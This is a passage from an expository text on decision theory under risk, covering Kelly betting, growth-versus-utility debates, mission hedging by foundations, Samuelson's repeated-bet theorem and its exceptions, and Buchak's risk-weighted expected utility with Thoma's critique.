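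The bettor stakes 45% of their capital on the first horse and 17.5% on the second, and keeps 37.5%. Log growth is 0.114 per race, compared with 0.081 for the best stake on the first horse alone. Securing a payout of 1 whichever horse wins would cost about 1.07, so there is no sure gain.

The unfavourable bet on the second horse even raises the bettor's expected money gain, from 16.7% of capital to 20.8%, because its protection lets the bettor put 45% on the first horse instead of 33%. Someone who cared only about expected money would ignore the second horse and stake everything on the first, for an expected gain of 50% and a 40% chance of losing it all.

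Regular rebalancing can also combine two investments that shrink over time into a portfolio that grows, the kind of result that Stutzer obtained. Suppose one asset doubles or falls to 45% of its value each year, with equal probability, while another loses 1% every year. Money left entirely in the first asset grows at ½ ln(2 × 0.45), or about −5.3% a year. An investor who holds half in each and restores the halves every year gets ½ ln(1.495 × 0.72), or about +3.7%. The first asset's expected return is +22.5%, so it is a bad investment only for someone who puts too much into it. Positive long-run growth always requires a positive expected return, so rebalancing cannot produce growth if every asset loses on average each year.

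Kelly betting is also uncomfortable. *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* (2015) puts a Kelly bettor's chance of ever falling to a tenth of their current wealth at about 10%.

### The dispute over growth and utility

Kelly's criterion and log utility recommend the same bets for different reasons, and some researchers have argued that the growth rate should replace utility. Peters and Adamou (2015) make this argument in *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*, using an example adapted from the 18th-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A merchant with $100,000 will gain $4,000 if a ship arrives, but there is a 5% chance of losing the ship, which would cost $30,000 to replace. An insurer offers to cover the ship and the lost profit for $1,800, which is $100 more than the expected loss. The insurance lowers the merchant's expected gain from $2,300 to $2,200 a month, but it raises the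 long-run growth rate of the merchant's wealth from 1.9% to 2.2% a month if the merchant keeps reinvesting in similar voyages.

The insurer's wealth grows faster too, because a loss of $34,000 is a much smaller proportion of its $1 million capital. With these figures, any fee between about $1,730 and $2,040 raises both parties' growth rates. If both cared only about expected money, no fee could benefit both, because whatever one gained the other would lose.

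Peters and Adamou object to the usual reliance on expected values. They argue that taking an expected value is like pooling the wealth of a hundred merchants, of whom five lose their ships, and sharing it out equally. This pooling already insures the merchants perfectly, so buying insurance as well looks pointless. But a single merchant can't pool wealth with imaginary copies of themselves, and should care about what happens to their own wealth over time.

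They acknowledge that their formula for growth is identical to the change in expected log utility. They consider their version more fundamental because it starts from how wealth grows, which can be observed, while a utility function has to be assumed.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, replied to a later article by Peters that made the same general case. They argue that expected utility theory ranks probability distributions and needs no parallel universes, since any decision under risk involves imagining outcomes that may never happen. The theory also applies to a choice made only once, for which a long-run average means little.

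They also give an example in which the growth rate is a very poor guide. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, for certain. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power −200,000. A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare disaster is so extreme. But A leaves the person with less than a cent, while B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving them with $10 million.

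The example counts against log utility as much as against the growth rate, because someone with log utility would also choose A. Expected utility theory can accommodate the example because it allows other utility functions. Peters and Adamou's calculation is correct for a merchant who reinvests through many voyages, but it does not show that every merchant should want the fastest long-run growth. Kelly had already conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the answer depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich.

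*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies investors who fix a strategy in advance and maximise the expected utility of their final wealth. It finds that even over long horizons, the best strategy generally depends on sequences of luck that almost never occur. The probability of an unusually lucky sequence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but wealth in that sequence also grows exponentially, and this growth can outweigh the falling probability.

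Their result can be checked on the gambler with the 60% tips. With square-root utility, the gambler stakes about 38% of their capital each time, which is what Kelly recommends for tips that are right 69% of the time. Their capital typically grows by only 0.1% per bet, compared with 2.0% at the stake Kelly recommends for 60% tips. A more cautious gambler, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, stakes about 10%, which is Kelly's recommendation for tips that are right only 55% of the time. Among utility functions whose aversion to proportional risks is the same at every level of wealth, only the logarithm leads the gambler to stake what Kelly recommends for the true 60%.

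Eden and colleagues then consider an investor who is nearly indifferent to risk when rich but extremely averse to ruin. A stock gains 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the rest, while cash loses 3% every period. Over a long horizon, this investor puts 87% in the stock and 13% in cash, even though cash is certain to lose money. Holding only the stock would almost surely make them rich eventually, so the cash protects them against a ruin that will almost surely never come. An observer who never saw such a ruin would find the cash holding puzzling.

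The authors do not endorse such behaviour. They leave open whether maximising expected utility is rational at all over very long horizons. Someone who doubts that it is has less reason to hold the 13% in cash for its own sake. But cash can also raise the growth rate. A log investor would hold even more of it, about 18%, which raises long-run growth from 1.0% to 1.6% per period.

### An unfair bet before an indivisible one

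A risk-averse person with no existing exposure can sometimes gain from a casino bet by using its outcome to decide whether to take a second gamble. *Pre-Decision Side-Bet Sequences* (Kaivanto and Peel, 2017) builds on a 1988 result by the decision theorist David Bell. Suppose someone with log utility and $10,000 can pay $5,000 for a ticket that pays $15,000 or nothing on a fair coin. They are indifferent to buying it, because an even chance of ending up with $20,000 or $5,000 is worth exactly $10,000 to them.

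Before deciding whether to buy the ticket, they bet at European roulette odds, with a 42.7% chance of winning $732.77 and a 57.3% chance of losing $573.33. They buy the ticket only if they win. The roulette bet loses about $15.50 on average and they would refuse it by itself, but the plan has a certainty equivalent of $10,030.69. With a fair side bet of the best size, the certainty equivalent would be $10,052.80.

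The plan works because a person with log utility becomes more willing to take a gamble of a given size as they get richer. At $10,000 they are indifferent to the ticket, at $10,700 they are better off buying it, and at $9,400 they are better off without it. After the side bet they have either $10,700 or $9,400, so they buy the ticket only if they won. If they would buy it whether they won or lost, the side bet would only add risk at bad odds.

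After a loss, the person may still be close enough to indifference that a smaller side bet at longer odds would help. Kaivanto and Peel find up to six such rounds, though the later ones are worth less than a cent.

The effect arises only when a person is close to indifference, cannot split the ticket, and has a utility function under which wealth affects how much risk they will accept. Even then, the gain is only about 0.3% of their wealth. If they could share the ticket equally with a friend, they would end with $15,000 or $7,500, which has a certainty equivalent of about $10,607. The gain from sharing is about twenty times the gain from the casino.

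### Owning shares in the harm one fights

In the covariance rule, money matters most when the chooser is poor, but for a charity it may matter most when the problem it works on gets worse. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, applies the rule to foundations and asks whether one that fights lung cancer should own tobacco shares.

In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, then learns both its investment returns and the level of the harmful activity, and finally spends the endowment on reducing that activity. Shifting money from asset k to asset j raises expected utility if

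Cov(U_A, rⱼ − rₖ) + E[U_A] · E[rⱼ − rₖ] > 0

where r is an asset's return and U_A is the value of an extra dollar to the foundation. This is the same rule as for the house owner, with the good that a dollar can do in place of the utility of personal wealth.

Suppose that smoking is equally likely to rise or fall. A dollar spent on a campaign prevents 2 units of harm if smoking has risen and 1 if it has fallen, perhaps because the campaign persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit. A foundation with $100 in cash prevents 150 units on average. Tobacco shares gain 20% if smoking rises and lose 24% if it falls, an expected loss of 2%. If the foundation holds the $100 in these shares instead, it prevents 240 units or 76, an average of 158. It gains from holding the shares even though it cares only about the expected number of units prevented.

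The argument depends on a dollar doing more good when the harm is greater. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* argues more generally that investors should hold assets whose returns are high when their giving is most cost-effective, and treats hedging against a worse world as one instance. If a charity works better when its cause is already winning, it should instead hold shares that rise then.

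Roth Tran considers several objections and weighs them with evidence from other studies.

Buying the shares may help the firm, because a higher share price could lower its cost of raising money. But in one model that she cites, green investors would have to account for at least 20% of the investment in a polluting firm before it switched to cleaner technology. Most foundations are far too small to have such an effect alone.

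Donors may object. About 64% of US private foundations received no donations in 2011, so they had no donors to lose. The risk is more serious for the 31% or so that received donations worth more than 5% of their spending.

**The holding may be repugnant.** The founder of an anti-smoking charity who lost their parents to lung cancer may refuse to own tobacco shares, however large the expected benefit. Roth Tran treats this aversion as lowering the foundation's utility, but if only the managers feel it, it may reflect their interests more than the charity's.

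The shares may also be a poor investment in the ordinary sense, with low expected returns or too much exposure to the market as a whole. And the hedge works only if the share price rises and falls with the harm. If investors already expect smoking to rise, the price will reflect it, and the foundation gains only if smoking rises more than they expected. A tobacco firm can also do well by cutting costs while smoking declines.

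Roth Tran concludes that foundations should decide case by case. She said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) that she was not arguing against divestment in general. Universities, for example, have broad missions that oil shares would not hedge. Some philanthropists want the opposite kind of portfolio. Evans reports in *Foundations own huge amounts of stocks. Are they using them for good?* (2025) that the donor MacKenzie Scott plans to fund her gifts from investments in ventures that share her aims.

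Even if the covariance is positive, the best holding may be small or zero. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* tests the strategy for donors who worry about the risks of rapid AI progress and might buy shares that would profit from it. Under most of the assumptions tested, an extra dollar did less good in the hedge than in an ordinary diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money.

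## Repeating an independent bet

The bettor with log utility and a wealth of 250 refused one coin toss that wins 150 or loses 100, and liked two independent tosses even less. Many people expect a long run of such tosses to be more attractive, because they think the wins and losses will balance out and leave the average gain. The bets here all have positive expected value, so risk is the only reason to refuse them.

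### Samuelson's lunch bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One of them, a "distinguished scholar", refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but he offered to take a hundred such bets. He explained that one toss was not enough for the law of averages to work in his favour, while a hundred made him virtually sure to come out ahead. According to Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, prices have risen about tenfold since then, so the stakes would now be about $2,000 and $1,000.

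The colleague was right about the odds. One bet gains $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $150. A hundred independent bets gain $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,500. He would finish ahead if he won at least 34 of them, and Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* puts the chance of losing money at about 1 in 2,300. The chance of losing more than $1,000 is about 1 in 60,000.

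Samuelson replied that being almost sure of a gain is not reason enough to bet. Someone who maximises expected utility also has to weigh the size of the possible losses, and the worst loss has grown from $100 to $10,000. He also considered the rule the colleague seemed to be following, which is to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Someone following that rule would risk a million dollars for a 51% chance of winning a million.

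Preferring whichever option is more likely to do better can also lead to a cycle. Suppose X has a 51% chance of gaining $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, Y is doing nothing, and Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of gaining $100. X does better than Y 51% of the time, and Y does better than Z 51% of the time. But if X and Z are independent, Z does better than X about 74% of the time, since X does better only when X gains $1 and Z loses $1.

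### The theorem and its proof

Samuelson's theorem applies to people who maximise the expected utility of their final wealth. If such a person would refuse a bet at every wealth level they could reach during a series of independent copies of it, they should refuse the whole series. For a hundred lunch bets, these levels run from $9,900 below the person's current wealth to $19,800 above it, the extremes they could reach after 99 bets.

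The proof starts from the last bet. Let W be current wealth, S the total result of the first 99 bets and X the result of the hundredth. Because X is independent of S,

E[u(W + S + X)] = Σ Pr[S = s] · E[u(W + s + X)]

< Σ Pr[S = s] · u(W + s) = E[u(W + S)]

The inequality holds because the person would refuse the hundredth bet whatever s turned out to be. So 100 bets are worse than 99. By the same argument, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none.

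Samuelson's sketch began with the decision to accept the first toss. The philosopher Lara Buchak objected that a person might accept the first bet because they foresee the later ones. Stefánsson avoids this objection by working backwards from the last bet, as above. The proof does not assume that anyone can stop partway, because the formula compares packages that the player must complete.

The argument depends mainly on the condition about every wealth level. *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid, 2002) credits the finance theorist Stephen Ross with the result that only linear and exponential utility functions lead people to refuse exactly the same bets at all wealth levels. The exponential form is u(w) = −e^(−aw), where a larger a means more aversion to risk.

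An exponential chooser refuses the lunch bet if a is above about 0.0048 per dollar. With a = 0.005, one bet has a certainty equivalent of −$1.65. The certainty equivalents of independent bets add for such a chooser, so a hundred bets are worth −$165. This person would pay up to $165 to avoid a package that gains $5,000 on average and almost never loses money. They would also refuse any fair coin toss in which they could lose $139, however large the prize. Hardly anybody has such preferences, so for most people the theorem's condition fails somewhere in the range, at least if the range is wide.

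Samuelson acknowledged the limit in his last footnote. He wrote that if "the single tosses become acceptable" at higher incomes and the penalty for losses does not become infinite at lower ones, "there might well be a long sequence" worth taking even for someone who refuses a single bet.

### Adding risks and dividing them

Samuelson thought his colleague should instead have asked for a hundred bets of one-hundredth the size, each winning $2 or losing $1.

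| Package | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full bet | $50 | $150 | 50% | −$100 |
| 100 full bets | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.04% | −$10,000 |
| 100 bets at one-hundredth the size | $50 | $15 | 0.04% | −$100 |

Both packages of a hundred independent bets almost always make money. Splitting one full bet into a hundred small ones keeps its expected gain and cuts its standard deviation to a tenth, while making a hundred full bets multiplies the standard deviation by ten.

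Dividing the stake can reverse the log bettor's decision. With two bets of half the size, each winning 75 or losing 50, they end with 400 a quarter of the time, 275 half the time and 150 a quarter of the time. This gamble is worth about 259.5 to them, more than the 250 they started with, so they should accept both bets.

A smooth utility curve is almost a straight line over a short enough stretch, so someone with such a curve will accept any favourable bet if the stakes are small enough. The theorem then applies in reverse, so a person who would accept the small bet at every wealth level in the range should accept any number of independent copies.

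Samuelson applied the distinction to insurance. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, even though a loss becomes less likely. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the largest loss per owner stays the same and each owner's result becomes more predictable. Owners who sell half their shares to newcomers reduce their risk even if the company covers no more ships.

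### How refused bets can become acceptable

The simplest exception is a utility function with a kink at the person's current wealth. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, suggest one for Samuelson's colleague, in which a dollar gained counts as 1 and a dollar lost as 2.5.

One bet: ½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25

Two bets: ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25

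So he would refuse one bet and accept two. A hundred bets score almost exactly 5,000, because an overall loss is so rare that the extra weight on losses barely affects the score. Someone who weighed losses ten times as heavily as gains would refuse seven bets but accept eight.

Suppose that the kink stays where it was when he made the decision. After the first bet he is either $200 above it or $100 below it. Either way, the second bet adds 50 to his score, which outweighs the 25 that the first bet subtracted. He would refuse a single lunch bet only if his wealth were within about $33 of the kink, so he does not meet the theorem's condition, though he is still maximising the expected utility of his final wealth.

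Samuelson knew that a corner in the utility function would let someone refuse even small favourable bets, but he called this a quibble. He could give the person a dollar to move them off the corner, then test their courage with a small enough bet. For the full-size lunch bet, the gift would have to be about $34.

The kink may instead move with the person's wealth, so that he judges every decision from what he owns at the time. He then refuses a single bet at every wealth level but accepts two if he judges them together. The theorem rules this out for someone who maximises the expected utility of final wealth, but he no longer does so. If he accepts the pair and can reconsider after the first bet, he will want to drop the second once he knows the result. Benartzi and Thaler therefore say that he would accept two bets only if he did not have to watch them being played out.

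Chew and Epstein (1988), in *The Law of Large Numbers and the Attractiveness of Compound Gambles*, show more generally that under theories broader than expected utility, a risk-averse person can refuse a bet at every starting wealth and still choose a package of many independent copies. The proof that this is impossible assumes that if adding a hundredth bet is worse after every possible result of the first 99, it is also worse before them. That step fails under these broader theories. Stefánsson shows that the theorem rests on it, and argues that people who think risk aversion can be rational have good reason to doubt that step.

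Even within expected utility theory, a person's utility function doesn't need a kink for them to accept a bundle of bets they would refuse singly. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, says that accepting long sequences of good bets is "quite usual" for expected-utility maximisers. Nielsen (1985) and Lippman and Mamer (1988), in *When Many Wrongs Make a Right*, had already studied the question. Ross looked for utility functions with what he called the eventual acceptance property. People with such a function will accept a package of independent bets once it is large enough, provided that the bets' expected gains stay above some fixed positive amount.

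This happens if large losses do not hurt too much, because the chance of an overall loss shrinks exponentially as the number of bets grows, even though the largest possible loss keeps growing. For the lunch bet, Hammarlid's condition implies that some finite number of bets becomes acceptable if more money is always welcome and the pain of losing x dollars stays below a fixed multiple of e^(γx), for some γ less than about 0.0048. The pain may therefore grow by almost 62% with every further $100 lost, but Hammarlid's formula requires more bets as the growth approaches that limit.

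*The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles* (Hellwig 1995) gives a sufficient condition for a stronger result, that a person will rank large enough packages by their expected value alone. The condition is that the person's absolute risk aversion goes to zero as wealth becomes extremely large or extremely negative. Absolute risk aversion, r(W) = −u″(W)/u′(W), is the curvature of the utility function divided by its slope, and it roughly measures how much a person dislikes a bet of a fixed dollar size. The kinked function with its corner rounded off meets the condition because it is straight far from the corner.

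Hammarlid also allows the bets to depend on each other. In one of his examples, a player moves between two states, gaining $2 on each visit to one and losing $1 on each visit to the other. A move from the losing state loses 12.5 cents on average. But the player spends 7/19 of the time in the winning state, so a long sequence gains about 10.5 cents per move. The sequence can be worth accepting even though moves from the losing state have negative expected value.

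### Refused bets that stay refused

Samuelson's theorem requires that a person refuse the single bet at every wealth level, which is hard to check. Several economists have looked for utility functions under which refusing it at one's current wealth is enough.

John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser introduced proper risk aversion in 1987. A person is properly risk-averse if they would always refuse to take together any independent bets that they would refuse separately. The bets need not be identical. If such a person refuses one lunch bet, they should also refuse two. The pair is then itself an undesirable bet, so adding a third cannot make the bundle worth taking, and the same reasoning applies to any number.

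*Standard Risk Aversion* (Kimball, 1993) proposed a stricter requirement that is easier to check. If a small drop in wealth makes a risk more painful to bear, then any undesirable independent risk must also make it more painful. Kimball proved that this holds exactly when absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence both fall as wealth rises. Absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how strongly uncertainty makes a person want to save. For log utility the two quantities are 1/W and 2/W, so both fall. Standard risk aversion implies proper risk aversion, which explains why the log bettor who refused one toss also refused two.

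Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, call a person risk-vulnerable if an independent background risk with no expected gain always makes them more cautious about other risks. A background risk is uncertainty that the current choice does not affect, such as the chance of losing one's job. Proper risk aversion implies risk vulnerability, but the reverse need not hold.

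The kinked colleague fails this test. Suppose he already faces a separate, unavoidable coin toss that will win or lose him $500. Either result leaves him well away from his kink. Adding the lunch bet raises his score by 50 if he wins the $500 and by 125 if he loses it, so he should accept a bet that he would refuse if his wealth were certain.

*Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) describes a tension between three requirements: that people refuse small favourable gambles, that they never prefer an option with a worse chance of reaching every amount of money, and that they take their background risk into account. This tension makes it harder to explain refusals of small bets by loss aversion. Most people have background risk, so someone who refuses the lunch bet because of loss aversion is probably ignoring the rest of their finances.

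For small risks, Pratt and Zeckhauser's condition reduces to r″ ≥ r′r, where r is absolute risk aversion and the primes mark its derivatives. Economists call this local properness. Gollier, Lindsey and Zeckhauser (1997), in *Investment Flexibility and the Acceptance of Risk*, report that all the familiar utility functions they know satisfy it. The kinked function does not, because it is not differentiable at the kink.

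All three conditions concern independent risks. They leave room for hedges such as the house owner's insurance.

### Whelan's thresholds

Whelan calculates how much wealth a person needs before they will accept a given number of compulsory bets. As economists usually do, he assumes that absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth, so richer people are more willing to take a bet of a given dollar size. His utility function is W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where W is wealth and a larger γ means more aversion to risk. Log utility corresponds to γ = 1.

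With γ = 2, utility is −1/W, and the wealth needed for one lunch bet takes only a line of algebra. The person accepts if

½ × 1/(W + 200) + ½ × 1/(W − 100) < 1/W

which simplifies to W > 400. For larger packages Whelan uses the exact probabilities of every possible number of wins and reports the smallest whole number of dollars at which the person accepts.

| Number of bets | Loss if every bet fails | Wealth needed, +$200 or −$100 | Wealth needed, +$110 or −$100 |
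|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $401 | $2,201 |
| 2 | $200 | $435 | $2,205 |
| 3 | $300 | $475 | $2,210 |
| 5 | $500 | $580 | $2,221 |
| 8 | $800 | $815 | $2,236 |
| 11 | $1,100 | $1,103 | $2,252 |

In both columns, the wealth needed rises with the number of bets. Someone with $420 would accept one lunch bet but refuse two, so a person who likes each bet by itself can reasonably refuse the package. A person may also accept a package but prefer a smaller one. With γ = 1.5 and bets that win $110 or lose $100, a person with $1,719 would accept twelve bets but would rather have six.

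Much of the rise in the threshold for the lunch bet comes from the danger of ruin. With γ = 2, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the person will not accept any chance of losing everything. Whelan considers only packages that leave the player with at least $1. The person therefore needs at least $1,101 to take eleven bets, and accepts them with $1,103. For the less generous bet, ruin is remote and the threshold rises by only about 2%.

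Whelan also offers a general argument. Let each bet have mean μ and variance σ². Approximating utility by its slope and curvature at the person's current wealth, he finds that they are indifferent to N bets when

r(W) = 2μ / (σ² + Nμ²)

The right-hand side falls as N grows, so larger packages require lower risk aversion and hence more wealth. For the lunch bet with γ = 2, the formula gives wealth thresholds of $500 for one bet and $1,000 for eleven, while the exact thresholds are $401 and $1,103.

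Whelan goes too far in concluding that any expected-utility maximiser with a smooth, concave utility function who is indifferent to N small favourable bets will refuse a larger number. An exponential chooser who is indifferent to one bet is also indifferent to a hundred, because their certainty equivalents add. Whelan's approximation leaves out terms as large as the one that produces his result. With those terms restored, the result for small bets depends on whether r″ is greater than r′r, which is local properness again. Decreasing risk aversion does not guarantee this condition. But Whelan's own utility functions satisfy Kimball's stricter condition, so anyone who has one of them and refuses a single lunch bet would not accept several.

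Whelan presents his results as contrary to Ross's, but the two make different assumptions about losing more than one owns. Ross allows wealth to become negative without limit and requires that the pain of negative wealth not grow too fast. Whelan rules out bets that could produce negative wealth. Under this restriction, the wealth needed to accept the bets rises with their number, even for his utility functions with γ below 1, which stay bounded as wealth approaches zero. For γ = 0.9, the wealth needed is $181 for one lunch bet, $234 for two and $306 for three.

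Bankruptcy shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose someone with square-root utility has $100, and a court will write off any debt they cannot pay. One lunch bet would leave them with $300 or nothing, an average utility of 8.7, so they refuse it and keep the $100, which has a utility of 10. Two bets would leave them with $500 a quarter of the time, $200 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average utility of 12.7, so they accept. The second bet is attractive partly because a creditor would bear $100 of the loss if both failed. This is one way to satisfy Samuelson's footnote, since losses beyond zero wealth do not reduce utility any further.

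Whelan doubts that any ordinary utility function explains the colleague's choices. A person with $10,001 would refuse a hundred lunch bets only if γ were above about 8.5, and would refuse a single one only if γ were above about 48. Empirical estimates of γ are far below both thresholds, so the colleague's odd choice was to refuse the single bet. Whelan thinks the colleague was either joking or not maximising expected utility, and considers loss aversion the most likely explanation.

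### The freedom to stop

Samuelson required anyone who accepted a sequence of tosses to complete it. If the player can stop at any time, the results change considerably. Suppose someone with γ = 2 has $390, just too little to accept a single lunch bet.

| Plan | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| No bets | $390.0 |
| One bet | $388.9 |
| Two bets, both compulsory | $377.0 |
| One bet, then a second only after a loss | $374.0 |
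| One bet, then a second only after a win | $392.0 |

A plan to bet once, and again only after a win, is worth taking, although a single bet is not and two compulsory bets are much worse. After a win the player has $590, more than the $401 at which another bet becomes worth taking. After a loss they have $290, at which another bet would be dangerous, so they stop. Quitting while ahead, which many gamblers recommend, is the worst plan because the player bets again only after a loss.

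Kaivanto and Peel's roulette player used the same trick, buying a ticket only after winning the side bet. This does not contradict Pratt and Zeckhauser's condition, because the player decides whether to take the second bet based on the result of the first.

In this example, the wealth needed to start falls from $401 with one available bet to $376 with two and $362 with three. Whelan credits the economist Christian Gollier with the general result, published in 1996, that under decreasing absolute risk aversion this threshold falls as the number of remaining rounds grows. This could explain why an expected-utility maximiser would refuse one bet and accept a sequence. But it explains the colleague's choice poorly, since he asked for a hundred bets and relied on the law of large numbers, which applies only over a long run.

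Being able to stop partway does not help someone who meets the condition of Samuelson's theorem. They would refuse the last bet at any wealth they might have by then, so they would also refuse the one before it, and so on back to the first. Someone with exponential utility gains nothing from seeing the result of the first bet before deciding on the second, because the result does not change whether they would accept the second.

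Gollier, Lindsey and Zeckhauser studied a related question, whether being able to postpone later decisions makes people take more risk at the start. If the first choice is between a risky project and a safe one, this flexibility never makes them more cautious. Anyone who would take the risky project when they had to fix all their decisions in advance would also take it when they could postpone the later ones.

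The effect can reverse when there are two risky projects to choose from. In one of the paper's examples, one project gives an investor with log utility a wealth of 1 or 3 at the end of the first period, at even odds. A riskier project replaces the 3 with an even chance of 4.5 or 2, which is worth the same to them because √(4.5 × 2) = 3. In the second period they can also take a coin toss that wins 2 or loses 1, which is worth taking only if their wealth is at least 2.

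If they had to commit to the toss in advance, they would refuse it because they might lose their last unit of wealth. They would then be indifferent between the two projects. If they can wait, they will take the toss whenever the first project goes well. The 3 is then worth √(5 × 2) ≈ 3.16 to them, while the chance of 4.5 or 2 is worth about 3.09. So they choose the safer project now because they can take a good bet later.

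## Risk attitudes applied to a lifetime of choices

Few people get to take a hundred coin tosses at once, but everyone takes thousands of small risks over a lifetime, on savings, jobs, trains and restaurants. Where risk is the only reason to refuse such bets, several philosophers argue that someone who would accept the whole series should accept each bet as it comes, and should therefore act almost as if indifferent to risk.

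### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility, which she set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, allows Samuelson's colleague to refuse one lunch bet at every level of wealth and still accept a hundred. It adds a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing at least so well into a weight. If a gamble's possible utilities are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, from worst to best, its risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

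REU = u₁ + Σ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) · r(probability of getting at least uⱼ), summed over j = 2, …, n

The chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse chooser has a convex r that lies below p. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p².

A chooser with utility linear in money and r(p) = p² assigns the lunch bet an REU of −$100 + 0.25 × $300 = −$25, and so refuses it at any level of wealth.

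If a gamble has probability p of reaching some amount, the squared weight p² is the chance that two independent plays both reach it. This chooser therefore values a gamble at the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result. The penalty for risk is half the average gap between the two results. For a long run of bets, that gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of bets, while the expected gain grows in proportion to the number.

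| Lunch bets, taken as a package | Expected gain | REU | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25.00 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $23.60 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $41.50 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $47,324 | $47.30 |

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Now suppose that Samuelson offers this chooser one lunch bet a day for three days, and that the chooser learns each result before the next offer. Whether they accept each bet depends on how they treat their own future choices.

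A naive chooser picks whichever plan looks best today, takes its first step, and reconsiders tomorrow. At the outset, no plan beats betting until the first win, a plan with an REU of $10.94, so they accept the first bet. On the second day only two bets remain, and the best plan for using them is worth −$6.25, so they stop. They end up with a single bet, which they valued at −$25 and would not have taken on its own.

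A sophisticated chooser predicts this and reasons backwards. They know they will refuse the third bet whatever has happened, which makes the second bet effectively the last, so they will refuse that too. The same reasoning applies to the first, so they take none of the bets.

A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and follows it, which gives a value of $10.94. After two losses, the plan requires a third bet that they would refuse if they were deciding afresh.

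With a hundred bets, the naive chooser does fairly well, taking 98 and refusing the last two. The sophisticated chooser still takes none.

### Thoma's argument

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that REU theory cannot defend the colleague after all. The argument has four steps.

1. Nobody faces just one risky choice. Even if the colleague never sees another coin toss, he will make many decisions of the same shape, such as taking an unreliable train that may leave him time for coffee instead of cycling and arriving punctually.
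2. A decision that leaves out part of the problem is rational only if the chooser has good reason to think that they would decide the same way with everything included. Thoma takes this standard from the philosopher James Joyce and extends it to the chooser's own future decisions.
3. The chooser is resolute.
4. As the number of repetitions of a gamble grows, its REU per repetition approaches its expected utility, as Buchak herself showed.

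A resolute REU maximiser who considers their whole life will therefore treat small bets almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would. If their utility is linear in money, they will be nearly indifferent to risk. The colleague's refusal then looks like a failure to consider the rest of his life, and his case no longer supports REU theory as it was meant to.

The fourth step holds exactly for repetitions of one gamble. For a mixture of different small gambles, Thoma says only that "we can speculate" that the same holds. This seems right for r(p) = p². If the rest of the colleague's finances are normally distributed and independent of the coin, he should accept a single lunch bet once their standard deviation exceeds about $90. Thoma suspects that he was already taking worse gambles every day by keeping his retirement savings in shares.

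A defender of REU theory can reject the second step or the third, but Thoma thinks either move creates problems for the theory. If people can look as far ahead as they like, someone with r(p) = p² who plans two commutes at a time will cycle, while the same person planning three at a time will take the train. REU theory can then support accepting every bet, refusing every bet or almost anything in between, depending on the horizon chosen. It gives little guidance, and r no longer describes what Buchak wanted it to describe, a stable character trait such as prudence.

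Suppose instead that people need not be resolute. The sophisticated colleague then gives up an almost certain gain, and would pay up to about $4,155 at the start to force himself to take all hundred bets (Thoma gives $4,004.56, but the formula yields the higher figure). Several critics of expected utility adopted resolute choice to avoid results like this. If the theory permits resoluteness without requiring it, the same r is again compatible with many patterns of behaviour.

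Thoma also points out that sophisticated choice need not block the argument. If the chooser never knows which bet will be the last, they cannot reason backward from it.

### Small and grand descriptions of a gamble

The usual motivation for REU theory is the Allais paradox. Stefánsson uses Allais-style prizes, which depend on which of a hundred tickets someone draws.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
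|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $3,500 | a prize common to both options |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | a prize common to both options |

If the common prize is $2,400, B is a sure thing, and many people choose it. If the common prize is nothing, many of the same people choose A. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of choices, because the common prize contributes equally to both options. REU theory allows it. With r(p) = p³ and utility linear in money, B is worth $2,400 and A about $2,368 in the first case, while A is worth about $126 and B about $94 in the second.

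These calculations treat "$0" and "$2,400" as complete outcomes, which decision theorists call a small-world description. In a grand-world description, each prize is replaced by everything that might follow from it, including the rest of an uncertain life. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that REU theory is by nature a grand-world theory, although small-world examples motivate it. On one natural grand-world version of the Allais gambles, the model in Buchak's book is risk-seeking. So the calculation above may not hold under a fuller description of the same choice.

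### Stefánsson's reply on behalf of risk aversion

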